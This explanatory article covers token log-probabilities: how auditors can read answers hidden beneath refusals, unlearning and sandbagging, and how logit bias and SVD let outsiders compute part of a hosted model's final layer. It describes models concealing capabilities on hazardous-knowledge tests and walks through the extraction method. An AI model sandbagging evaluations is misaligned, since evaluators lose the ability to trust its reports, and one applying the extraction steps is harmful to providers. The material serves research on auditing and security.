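# Token log-probabilities as evidence of suppressed knowledge and as a model-stealing risk

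## Token log-probabilities and the reasons a model may not answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it scores every token it could write next, and some companies that sell access to their models give customers part of those scores as log-probabilities. Auditors want these numbers because a model can decline a question while ranking the right answer just below the refusal. People trying to copy a model want them too. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used such outputs to compute the last layer of two OpenAI models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found much the same leak at the same time but preferred to call it a feature, since outsiders can use it to check what a provider is serving.

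### From a prompt to probabilities

The model first turns the prompt into a hidden state, a list of h numbers from which it predicts the next token. The length h is called the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues report that h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA models, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model then multiplies the hidden state by a final matrix, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one raw score per token, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, and they don't add up to a fixed total.

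The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and v for the size of the vocabulary, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. The log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of pᵢ. Because probabilities never exceed 1, logprobs never exceed 0. A logprob near 0 means that the model gives the token a probability near 1.

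A toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens. Its developer has trained it to decline when a prompt asks for the capital of Australia.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5 | 148.41 | 0.8618 | −0.149 |
| Canberra | 3 | 20.09 | 0.1166 | −2.149 |
| Sydney | 1 | 2.72 | 0.0158 | −4.149 |
| Perth | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0058 | −5.149 |

The exponentials add up to 172.22, and each probability is one row's share of that total. Someone who reads only the text gets "Sorry" 86 times in 100, or every time if the software always picks the likeliest token. Someone who has the last column can also see that Canberra is second and about 7.4 times as likely as Sydney, since their logits differ by 2 and exp(2) is about 7.4.

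Now add 10 to all four logits. The last two columns stay exactly as they were, because every exponential grows by the same factor, exp(10), above and below the line of the fraction, and the factor cancels. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula leads to the same place:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zᵥ))

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number shared by all tokens, here 5.149. A user can therefore calculate the exact differences between logits from the log-probabilities, but not the logits' absolute level.

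A low log-probability on the right answer may only mean that the model gives a refusal a higher logit. Suppose that before its refusal training the toy model gave "Sorry" a logit of 0, so Canberra had a log-probability of −0.211, or 81%. If training raises the logit of "Sorry" to 5 and changes no others, Canberra's log-probability falls to −2.149, although its logit is the same and still 2 above Sydney's. The example is idealised, because real training shifts many logits at once. But the gap between right and wrong answers is often better evidence of what the model knows than the log-probability of the right answer alone.

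### What an API returns and accepts

Customers reach a commercial model through an API, the interface through which their software sends prompts and receives replies. The least it can return is sampled text. Many APIs have also offered top-k log-probabilities, meaning those of only the k likeliest tokens at each position. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, sets the maximum k at 20. If the token the model wrote falls outside the top 20, the API reports a placeholder of −9999.0 in place of its true value. The reply also has a separate slot for the log-probabilities of a refusal message. (Which providers still offer any of this, and on which models, has changed a good deal since 2024.)

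Google's API also returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers, gives an example in which the model labels the sentiment of a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. The log-probabilities are −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". Exponentiating them gives probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. The remaining probability, just under 1%, belongs to tokens that the API didn't list, and a top-k reply doesn't show how it is divided among them.

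Log-probabilities of text that the user supplies are more useful to an auditor. The user writes out the question with a candidate answer, and the server scores each token, so the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, documentation for software that runs models, describes one setting that returns the top log-probabilities for every token of the prompt and another that returns the raw logits. People who run a model on their own machines can usually get log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In vLLM's *sampling params*, part of the code of an open-source model server, setting the number of log-probabilities to −1 returns all of them. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the complete list of logits.

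Top-k output differs in practice because each list depends on the tokens the model has already written. Once it has written "Sorry", the next list holds likely continuations of "Sorry". The first token of a suppressed answer may appear in the first list, but its later tokens may not appear in any list.

An API may also accept a logit bias, a number that the user assigns to a chosen token and the API adds to that token's logit before sampling. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100 and says that the extremes should ban a token or force its selection. In the toy model, a bias of −100 on "Sorry" raises Canberra to 84% and leaves its log-probability lead over Sydney at 2. Developers use logit bias for routine tasks such as restricting a classifier to its permitted labels. It is more powerful when the API also returns top-k log-probabilities, because a user can push an unlisted token into the top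 k with a known bias and then correct for that bias. Extraction attacks started from this technique.

### Scoring a whole answer

Most answers run to several tokens. The model assigns each token a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Its logarithm is therefore a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | prompt, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

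where T is the number of tokens. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 gets −0.693 − 0.105 − 1.609 = −2.407, or 9%.

The same sum works for refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too readily, takes a fixed list of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", computes the probability of each as a product over its tokens, and adds the results to get a single refusal probability for the prompt. This sum misses refusals worded in ways that aren't on the list, so it underestimates the chance that a model using them will refuse. If one listed phrase begins with another, the longer phrase's probability is counted twice.

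Answer length also distorts the scores. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones regardless of quality. A model also splits its probability between correct answers with different wording, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Evaluators can divide the sum by the number of tokens, compare only answers of equal length, or recast the question as multiple choice so that every answer is one letter. Multiple choice is convenient, but the change of format can affect whether the model refuses.

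### Four causes of a missing answer

When a model doesn't give the right answer, an auditor wants to know whether it holds the answer anyway. Suppressed knowledge is knowledge that a model still holds but does not state when asked. Absent knowledge is knowledge that it never had, or no longer holds in any recoverable form. Ignorance, trained refusal, unlearning and sandbagging can each leave the same hole in the text. (A provider's content filter can also remove an answer, but that happens outside the model, and OpenAI's API marks such replies with a code of their own.)

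The simplest reason is **ignorance**: the model never learned the fact from its training data, so it either responds that it doesn't know or guesses. Ignorance is hard to confirm. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out that the ideal proof would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably leaves the subject out, which is too expensive to be practical. They instead used a benchmark's questions about fictional authors, a substitute that isn't possible for a real pathogen.

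**Trained refusal** comes from teaching a model to decline certain requests, usually because they are harmful. It reads much like an admission of ignorance. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests from shared templates, such as one asking for somebody's phone number. One version named a person who doesn't exist and the other a real and sensitive target, and the models declined both. The two kinds of refusal largely shared a direction in the models' internal activations (the cosine similarity peaked between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions), and the signals specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later layers. The two kinds therefore differ internally, but detecting the difference this way requires access to those activations.

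A refusal also doesn't show that the model lacks the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers first asked each question without its options, ten times for Llama-3.1-8B and eight for Qwen3-8B, and counted refusals. They then asked the original question with its options and took the likeliest next token. It was almost always one of the four letters, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten runs, and the models picked the correct letter about as often on those as on questions they never refused. Choosing among four options is easier than writing the answer out, so this doesn't prove that either model could have supplied the hazardous detail unaided. But the models also refused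 questions that they got wrong, so their refusals carried almost no information about whether they knew the answer.

**Unlearning** is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and the result depends heavily on the method. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into three families. Rejection-based methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions on the forbidden subject. Feature-randomising methods, of which RMU is the best known, scramble the model's internal representation of the subject. Gradient-ascent methods lower the probability of the original answers. In tests on WMDP's biology questions, a rejection-trained model said in conversation that it didn't know but still scored high on multiple choice, so it had learned to hide the knowledge. The RMU model did lose the knowledge by that measure, yet it declined only 1.36% of the questions,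 slightly fewer than the 1.85% declined by the untouched model. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over cardiovascular risks, an RMU model made up a description, and a model treated by gradient ascent produced repetitive nonsense.

Unlearning can therefore leave knowledge suppressed, absent, or somewhere in between. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) proposes a three-level scale, from behavioural suppression at the bottom to true forgetting at the top. It places most gradient-based methods at the bottom level and treats true forgetting in large models as an open problem.

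**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities, and notes that developers might cause it by accident, for example through shallow unlearning that fails to remove a dangerous skill. The boundary between sandbagging and the previous cause is therefore unclear. A sandbagging model may give wrong answers without ever refusing.

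*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests models with a method psychologists have long used to detect feigned memory loss. On forced-choice questions, someone who doesn't know the answers scores around chance, and scoring well below chance requires knowing the right answers. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser would get 25 correct on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a score of 10 would be very hard to explain by ignorance. But when the small models in that study were prompted to underperform, they mostly drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A more capable model that was sandbagging could also avoid detection by aiming for 25.

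### Checking that a dangerous capability is gone

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to confirm that unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. On four-option questions, the developer hopes for a score of about 25%, which is what guessing would produce. A model without the knowledge would score that, but so would one that competently hides what it knows. If the evaluator grades written replies and counts every refusal as an error, a model that has forgotten nothing can score 0%. *My Answer is C* (2024) describes a similar case that arose by accident, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in the "moral scenario" part of a general-knowledge test. The model failed the subject completely when graded on its text, but got a very different result when graded on the probabilities of its first token.

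Reading more transcripts doesn't necessarily help. Dingeto (2026) notes in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* that a model that hides an answer and one that never knew it can produce the same wrong output. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging models trained to imitate a weaker model went undetected by evaluators who relied on what the models wrote.

The mistake matters because the developer can relax other safeguards around a subject only if the knowledge is absent. If it is suppressed, removing them because of a good test score exposes a capability that a reworded prompt might bring out. How thoroughly the knowledge must be removed depends on what the developer plans to do next. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, and accepts that a little further training may bring some of it back. That standard could be good enough for a model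 that stays behind an API with no fine-tuning option, but it is too weak for a developer who plans to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads them can do the further training.

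## The case for access: answers visible beneath a refusal

An outside evaluator checking whether a dangerous capability is gone usually has only the model's text to go on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators miss capabilities, because sampling can't cover the huge range of possible inputs and results depend on which prompting techniques they try. Log-probabilities would let them directly estimate how well a model performs, using fewer samples. That matters when time is short, as it was for two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, who had less than a week with the model. But the main advantage for an auditor is that log-probabilities can show an answer when the text contains only a refusal.

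### A worked refusal

Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline questions about baking. An auditor asks which gas makes bread dough rise and offers four options: oxygen (A), carbon dioxide (B), nitrogen (C) and helium (D). The model nearly always replies "I can't help with that". The API also returns log-probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| First token | Probability | Log-probability | Share among the four letters |
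|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.950 | −0.051 | – |
| B | 0.020 | −3.912 | 80% |
| A | 0.002 | −6.215 | 8% |
| C | 0.002 | −6.215 | 8% |
| D | 0.001 | −6.908 | 4% |

The four letters together have a probability of 0.025, and other tokens share the remaining 0.025. B accounts for 0.020 of the letters' total, or 80%. A model that had learned nothing about dough would probably give each letter a share much closer to 25%.

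To see this, the auditor has to divide each letter's probability by the letters' total. Grading the text gives the model a score of 0 on the question, and crediting it with the undivided probability of the right answer gives 0.02, which makes the model look almost as ignorant. One question proves little, because even a guessing model ranks some letter first, and a high rank may not amount to knowledge. But over a few hundred questions the auditor gets a score to compare with chance, which refusals alone can't provide.

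As in the Canberra example, a firmer refusal doesn't hide the answer any better. If further training raises the probability of "I" to 0.999 and leaves the other logits unchanged, B's probability falls to 0.0004, but B still has 80% of the total probability on the letters.

### What sampling would cost

Without log-probabilities, the auditor could ask the same question over and over and wait for a letter to turn up. If a token has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing it at least once with 95% confidence therefore takes

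n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

samples. The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. B needs 149 samples and D needs 2,995. One call with log-probabilities shows both, as long as D makes the list. Under the firmer refusal, B alone would need about 7,500 samples, and the call with log-probabilities would cost the same as before.

Seeing B once doesn't show that it is more likely than the other letters. Only one reply in 40 starts with a letter, so collecting 100 letters takes about 4,000 samples, and the estimate of B's share of those letters would still have a standard error of 4 percentage points.

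Repeated sampling is practical for a single question but becomes a serious burden across a whole benchmark. OpenAI lets a customer request up to 128 replies at once and cap their length, so 149 one-token samples take two requests. For WMDP's 3,668 questions, 149 samples per question means about 547,000 samples in total, and 2,995 per question means about 11 million, compared with 3,668 calls if the API returns log-probabilities.

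The auditor could also raise the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At OpenAI's maximum of 2, B would go from about one forty-eighth as likely as "I" to about one seventh as likely. But irrelevant tokens would also become more likely, and the auditor would be testing the model at a setting few customers use. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so no number of samples will produce a B.

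Longer answers are harder to find by sampling, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which the formula above gives 300,000 to 3 billion samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that n samples almost always give an estimate of zero for an event much rarer than 1/n, so they can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Both papers study how often a behaviour occurs across random prompts, not across repeated replies to one prompt, but the arithmetic of sampling is the same.

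Log-probabilities also make ordinary test scores more precise, even when the model refuses nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the randomness of the model's answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so the choice of questions contributes 1/12 and the randomness of the answers 1/6. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total variance, and asking six times removes five ninths. Reading the probability of the right token removes all the variance from random answers, two thirds of the total, with one call per question. On a test of 100 questions, this reduces the standard error from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

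This only works if the model gives its answer straight away. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final letter depends on the particular reasoning it wrote, and Miller recommends repeated sampling instead. This is a significant restriction because many leading systems now reason before they answer.

### Reading a list and scoring an answer

In the baking example, the auditor read the answer off a list, which requires an API that returns top-k log-probabilities for the tokens the model writes. If a provider offers this feature to all customers, an auditor can use it without asking permission from the company being audited. This is probably the best argument for open access over special arrangements.

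The user doesn't need much technical skill either. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool that works this way with OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. It colours each token by its probability and shows the alternatives when the user hovers over it. In the baking example, the tool would colour the "I" dark green, which marks very high confidence, and the auditor would have to hover over it to find B. The colours are designed to reveal low confidence, so somebody who looked only at them would see a confident refusal.

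The length of the list also affects which letters the auditor can see. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gave a maximum of 5 alternatives per position, which the company later raised to 20. A list of 5 would show "I" and B, but ordinary openings such as "The" could fill the remaining places ahead of the other letters. Even a list of 20 might omit D, because the other tokens share a probability of 0.025, enough for 25 of them to match D's 0.001. The auditor can still set an upper limit on a missing letter's probability, since no unlisted token can be likelier than the last one listed.

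The alternative is for the auditor to supply a candidate answer and have the server score it. OpenAI's log-probability setting doesn't allow this because it covers only output tokens. vLLM allows it through prompt log-probabilities, which are available to people who run their own models. vLLM also has an intermediate setting that returns log-probabilities for up to 128 tokens the user names. With it, the auditor can get log-probabilities for all four letters even if some rank outside the top 20.

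Scoring works for answers of any length. In a free-text version of the baking question, the auditor would score "Carbon dioxide" against "Oxygen", "Nitrogen" and "Helium". The refusal lowers the first-token probability of all four by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Scoring requires the auditor to have a candidate answer in mind, so unlike reading a list, it can't turn up an answer nobody thought of. On a hazardous subject, this requirement is partly an advantage, because an evaluator with an answer key can test the model without getting it to write anything dangerous.

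Scoring is useful for more than studying refusals. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses token probabilities to investigate which documents a developer trained a model on. The auditor submits a text and receives the probability of each token, without access to the model's parameters. Losing the feature would therefore affect people who check for copyrighted or private training data as well as those who test for dangerous capabilities.

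### When the first token isn't the answer

The baking example was easy because its options were lettered. In a free-text reply, the first token often has no content. Epifantsev and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse open-ended WMDP questions, it began its reply with "The" 31.2% of the time and "To" 28.2% of the time. A list of alternatives to "The" may give no information about what the model would have written five words later.

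Multiple choice doesn't entirely solve this. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. A model may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that the letter comes too late, or "A possible answer could be C", so that the first token, "A", is a valid letter but the wrong one. The effect on scores can be very large. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised Gemma-2-9B's first-token score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 33.9% to 70.2%, but lowered Ministral-8B's from 62.1% to 57.0%.

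The older comparison in *My Answer is C* supports the same conclusion. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the written answer on up to 66% of the questions in an opinion-survey set. Refusals explain part of this mismatch, which is the part an auditor is looking for. The rest is measurement error from other causes, such as conversational openings. On MMLU, the same model scored 41.0% on its written answers but only 34.9% on its first tokens, so a low first-token score is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. For the largest Llama 2 model, the mismatch was only about 13% on both sets of questions.

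The token "I" is ambiguous too, as it can open either a refusal or an answer. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for building and studying dialogue systems, measured how closely "I" tracks refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. It averaged the model's first-token probabilities over a set of harmful requests and, separately, over a set of harmless ones. "I" averaged 0.95 on the harmful requests, the same figure as in the baking example. The most likely token on the harmless requests was "Here", at only 0.26.

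Epifantsev and colleagues checked the token against what the models went on to write. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" began 99.5% of the 3,713 replies that they counted as refusals and 1.7% of the 32,967 others. For Qwen3-8B they used two tokens, "I" and "As" (as in "As a language model"). One or the other began 94.4% of 375 refusals and 0.8% of 28,969 other replies.

The reliability of these indicators depends on how often the model refuses. Based on the Llama figures, about 87% of the replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen refused far less often, so only about 60% of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals, despite the low false-alarm rate. An auditor who treats the first token as a sign of refusal should recalculate this percentage for every model.

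A more careful measure is the total refusal probability, which sums the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal phrases. Suppose that after "I" the baking model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.60, "'m sorry" 0.35 and "believe" 0.05. Since "I" itself has probability 0.95, "I cannot" has probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.570 and "I'm sorry" has probability 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3325, for a total refusal probability of 0.9025.

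The remaining 0.0475 goes to "I believe", which probably leads to an answer. That is nearly twice the combined probability of the four letters, and an auditor who reads only the first list would miss it. To compute the total, the auditor needs either prompt log-probabilities to score each phrase on the list or a model they can run locally.

The measure can also reveal the opposite problem, in which a model still answers but is becoming more likely to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked the total refusal probability of Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training. On a request to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages, even though the overall quality of the model's responses held up. The paper interprets this as fragility, since a small change to the prompt could make the model refuse.

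### Forced letters and open questions on WMDP

The forced-letter study by Epifantsev and colleagues tests the auditors' claim on real hazardous-knowledge questions. The researchers made the questions open-ended by removing the options and rewording the 830 that depended on them, so that "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". They sampled replies of up to 256 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". Llama-3.1-8B refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen3-8B in 1.3%.

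The models' forced letters were correct about as often on the questions they had refused as on the rest. For Llama, this held both for questions it refused in one to five of its ten runs and for those it refused in six or more, and the researchers found no statistically significant correlation between refusals and correct letters. Earlier studies they cite also found that a model that refuses in one format may still reveal the refused knowledge in another.

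A further experiment looked at what made the refusals go away. It used 154 questions that Llama refused in most of its open-ended runs but got right by letter. The four options were present throughout, and only the instructions varied. With no instruction to answer by letter, the probability of "I" stayed at roughly 0.34 to 0.52, even when the prompt said that the question was multiple choice. Telling the model to reply with a single letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of the instruction had much the same effect. (The 0.75 isn't an accuracy rate, because the researchers had already selected questions that the model got right.)

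This is good evidence that a model can still have knowledge it refuses to give, but weaker evidence that an auditor needs log-probabilities to find it. Once the prompt asked for a letter, the model would normally have written one, and anyone could have graded it from the text. Log-probabilities add more when a model refuses regardless of the format, as Llama-2-7B-Chat did on its moral questions.

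Log-probabilities also avoid a problem with the forced-letter method, which changes the behaviour under test. A forced-letter score measures what the model knows with its refusals mostly switched off, so it can't show whether the model would refuse a user who asked the question openly. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results next to multiple-choice ones for this reason. With log-probabilities, the auditor can sometimes measure both knowledge and refusal from one reply. In the baking example, the model had a 95% chance of opening with "I", yet of the probability it gave to the answer letters, 80% was on the right one.

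It is unclear how far the WMDP result generalises. Both models have only about 8 billion parameters, and the Qwen version of the prompt experiment had only 40 questions that the model had refused and got right. A larger model might keep refusing when told to give a letter, or might hold knowledge that shows up in its hidden states but not in its output probabilities.

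## The case for restriction: recovering part of a model from its log-probabilities

The API features that show an auditor what a model knows but refuses to say can also let a customer calculate some of the model's weights, which providers normally keep secret. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, counts weights among a provider's most valuable assets and lists their theft through an API as a known attack. Many providers also hide basic facts such as a model's size. OpenAI left these out of its GPT-4 technical report, and Carlini and colleagues quote two reasons from that report, competition and safety. The safety concern is that a model is easier to attack when attackers know more about it.

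Carlini and colleagues' attack needs little more than linear algebra. They thought of it in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the APIs of commercial models.

### Many logits from few numbers

Call the hidden state g, the final matrix W and the list of logits z. The model's last step is then

z = W · g

The model computes a token's logit by multiplying each number in the token's row of W by the matching number in g and adding up the products. A LLaMA model with h = 4,096 computes 32,000 logits from 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the h columns of W, so all the lists a model can produce lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

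The toy model from the Canberra example illustrates this if we give it a hidden dimension of 2. The table shows its logits for three prompts, the first of which is the question about Australia's capital.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, g = (2, 0) | Prompt 3, g = (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | (1, 2) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Canberra | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Sydney | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
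| Perth | (2, −1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For prompt 1, the logit of "Sorry" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

This model's four logits always lie on a two-dimensional plane within the four-dimensional space of possible values. On every prompt, Canberra's logit is 3 times Sydney's, and Perth's is 2.5 times Sydney's, minus half that of "Sorry". An outsider who works out these two rules can predict the logits for Canberra and Perth from those for Sydney and "Sorry" on any new prompt, without seeing W.

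Returning log-probabilities instead of logits hardly protects the model. The outsider can subtract the average log-probability from each one, which cancels the number shared by all the tokens. For prompt 1 this gives 2.75, 0.75, −1.25 and −2.25, the same values as subtracting the average logit from each logit. These centred lists still occupy at most h dimensions.

### Counting the dimensions

The outsider has to find h from the outputs. Carlini and colleagues send many random prompts and make the resulting lists of logits the columns of a matrix Q. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard procedure that splits a matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of one number per token, one number per prompt and an overall size, called its singular value. Each entry of Q is the sum, over all patterns, of the token's number times the prompt's number times the singular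 value. The number of singular values above zero is the number of dimensions that the columns occupy.

For the three prompts in the table, the singular values are 15.32, 3.92 and 0. The last is zero because the logits for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so they add no new direction. A hundred more prompts would still give only two values above zero.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the remaining singular values are small instead of zero. If Perth's logit on prompt 3 came back as 4.01, the third singular value would be about 0.004. The outsider looks for a sudden drop, which Carlini and colleagues locate at the largest ratio between neighbouring values. Here the ratio is about 4 between the first two values and more than 900 between the last two, so h is 2.

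Finding the drop in singular values takes slightly more than h prompts. Pythia-1.4B, an open model, has a hidden dimension h of 2,048. After 1,024 prompts, all 1,024 singular values are large, so h could be 1,024 or more. After 2,048 prompts, each additional prompt adds only a tiny singular value. The outsider needs log-probabilities for only slightly more than h tokens per prompt, rather than the whole vocabulary, so finding h takes far fewer log-probabilities than finding W.

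### Recovering the final layer

The outputs also contain most of the information in W. In the toy model, the outsider can use the logits for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns of a new matrix, whose rows are then (5, 2) for "Sorry", (3, 6) for Canberra, (1, 2) for Sydney and (0, 4) for Perth. These aren't the true rows, but they preserve the relations between tokens, so Canberra's row is still 3 times Sydney's. The new matrix equals W · G, where G is a 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the hidden states for the two prompts, which the outsider doesn't know.

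Carlini and colleagues build their version from the patterns and singular values of the SVD, because using more than h prompts improves numerical precision. They also end up with W · G for some unknown h-by-h matrix G.

Further queries can't remove G altogether. A developer could in principle rewrite the earlier layers so that they produced G⁻¹ · g in place of g, and replace W with W · G. The logits would be

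(W · G) · (G⁻¹ · g) = W · g

and customers would see exactly the same outputs as before. Carlini and colleagues prove that some such ambiguity exists in all the common transformer designs. (Log-probabilities leave a second, smaller gap. Adding the same h numbers to every row of W shifts all the logits equally and changes no probability, so the outsider can't detect it.)

The unknown part, G, is much smaller than the part recovered. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens, so W has about 156 million entries, while G would have 2.4 million, or 1.5% as many.

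### Filling in the missing logits

All of this assumes that the attacker has complete lists of logits. If an API returns only top-k log-probabilities, the attacker can use logit bias to recover the rest.

Suppose the toy model's API returns only two log-probabilities per query. The attacker wants the value for Perth, which ranks last on prompt 1, and uses "Sorry" as the reference token R because it ranks first. Adding a bias of B = 10 to Perth raises its logit to 10, while "Sorry" stays at 5, so the API returns both.

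Write S for the logarithm of the softmax total after the bias. With i for the token that the attacker wants and y for the log-probabilities that the API returns,

y_R = z_R − S

y_i = z_i + B − S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S:

y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B

Moving B to the other side gives the difference between the original logits:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the example, the API returns −5.008 for "Sorry" and −0.008 for Perth. The formula gives −5.008 + 0.008 + 10 = 5, which matches the table. Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −B where it should have +B. Their version would give −15, which is impossible because "Sorry" had the higher logit to begin with. The equivalent equation in Finlayson and colleagues has the right sign.

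An API that lists five log-probabilities lets the attacker measure four tokens per query, because the reference token takes the fifth place. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries. Both teams also found a way to use all five places, but it requires subtracting nearly equal numbers, which magnifies rounding errors. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the four-token method recovered each logit to 23 bits of precision on average, and the five-token method to only 11.5. The five-token method also needed more queries in practice, because some had to be repeated.

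The attacker has to do this for more than h prompts. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by giving one token a large bias and four others a slightly smaller one. The model then writes the favoured token repeatedly while the other four stay in the list. Each repetition lengthens the text, so a single reply gives log-probabilities for several different prompts.

Finlayson and colleagues also had to deal with OpenAI's API returning slightly different numbers for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model were running on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left two tokens unbiased. Biasing the other tokens doesn't change the gap between these two log-probabilities, so they could use the gap to identify which copy had answered. With four copies and three measured tokens per query, a complete list of log-probabilities takes about 133,000 queries.

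An attacker can recover logits without log-probabilities if the API accepts a logit bias and always returns the most likely token. The attacker raises another token's bias until it displaces the top token. On prompt 1, Canberra overtakes "Sorry" once its bias exceeds 2, so the logits differ by 2. The best method of this kind in Carlini and colleagues adjusts many tokens at once and needs 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the four-token method. Their attack requires logit bias, and they note that it worked only because a few providers offered that setting. The security argument is therefore strongest against logit bias, alone or combined with log-probabilities, and much weaker against an API that returns top-k log-probabilities but accepts no bias.

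### Checks on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models whose weights are public, so that they could compare the results with the truth.

| Model | True h | Recovered h | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
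| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The last column is the root-mean-square error per weight after the researchers used the true weights to find the best-fitting G. A thief wouldn't have the true weights, so the column measures how much of W the outputs contain, not how close a thief would get to the original numbers. A randomly initialised matrix differs from the true weights by about 2 × 10⁻², which is 33 to 670 times the errors in the table.

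On GPT-2 Small, the method estimated h as 757, 11 below the true value of 768. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden states on 10,000 queries and found that these states varied in only 757 directions at the model's usual numerical precision. At higher precision they varied in all 768, though extremely little in about a dozen. The attack had correctly measured the dimensions the model was using, so in general it gives a lower limit on h if the outputs are clean.

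The same outputs can also reveal how a model rescales the hidden state just before the final matrix. Most language models use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm for this. LayerNorm first subtracts the average, which reduces the number of dimensions by one, but a constant that the model adds afterwards usually hides the reduction. Subtracting the average output over all prompts removes the constant, and the measured number of dimensions then falls by one for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on several models with known designs, then used it to show that OpenAI's ada and babbage used LayerNorm.

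### Results on OpenAI's models

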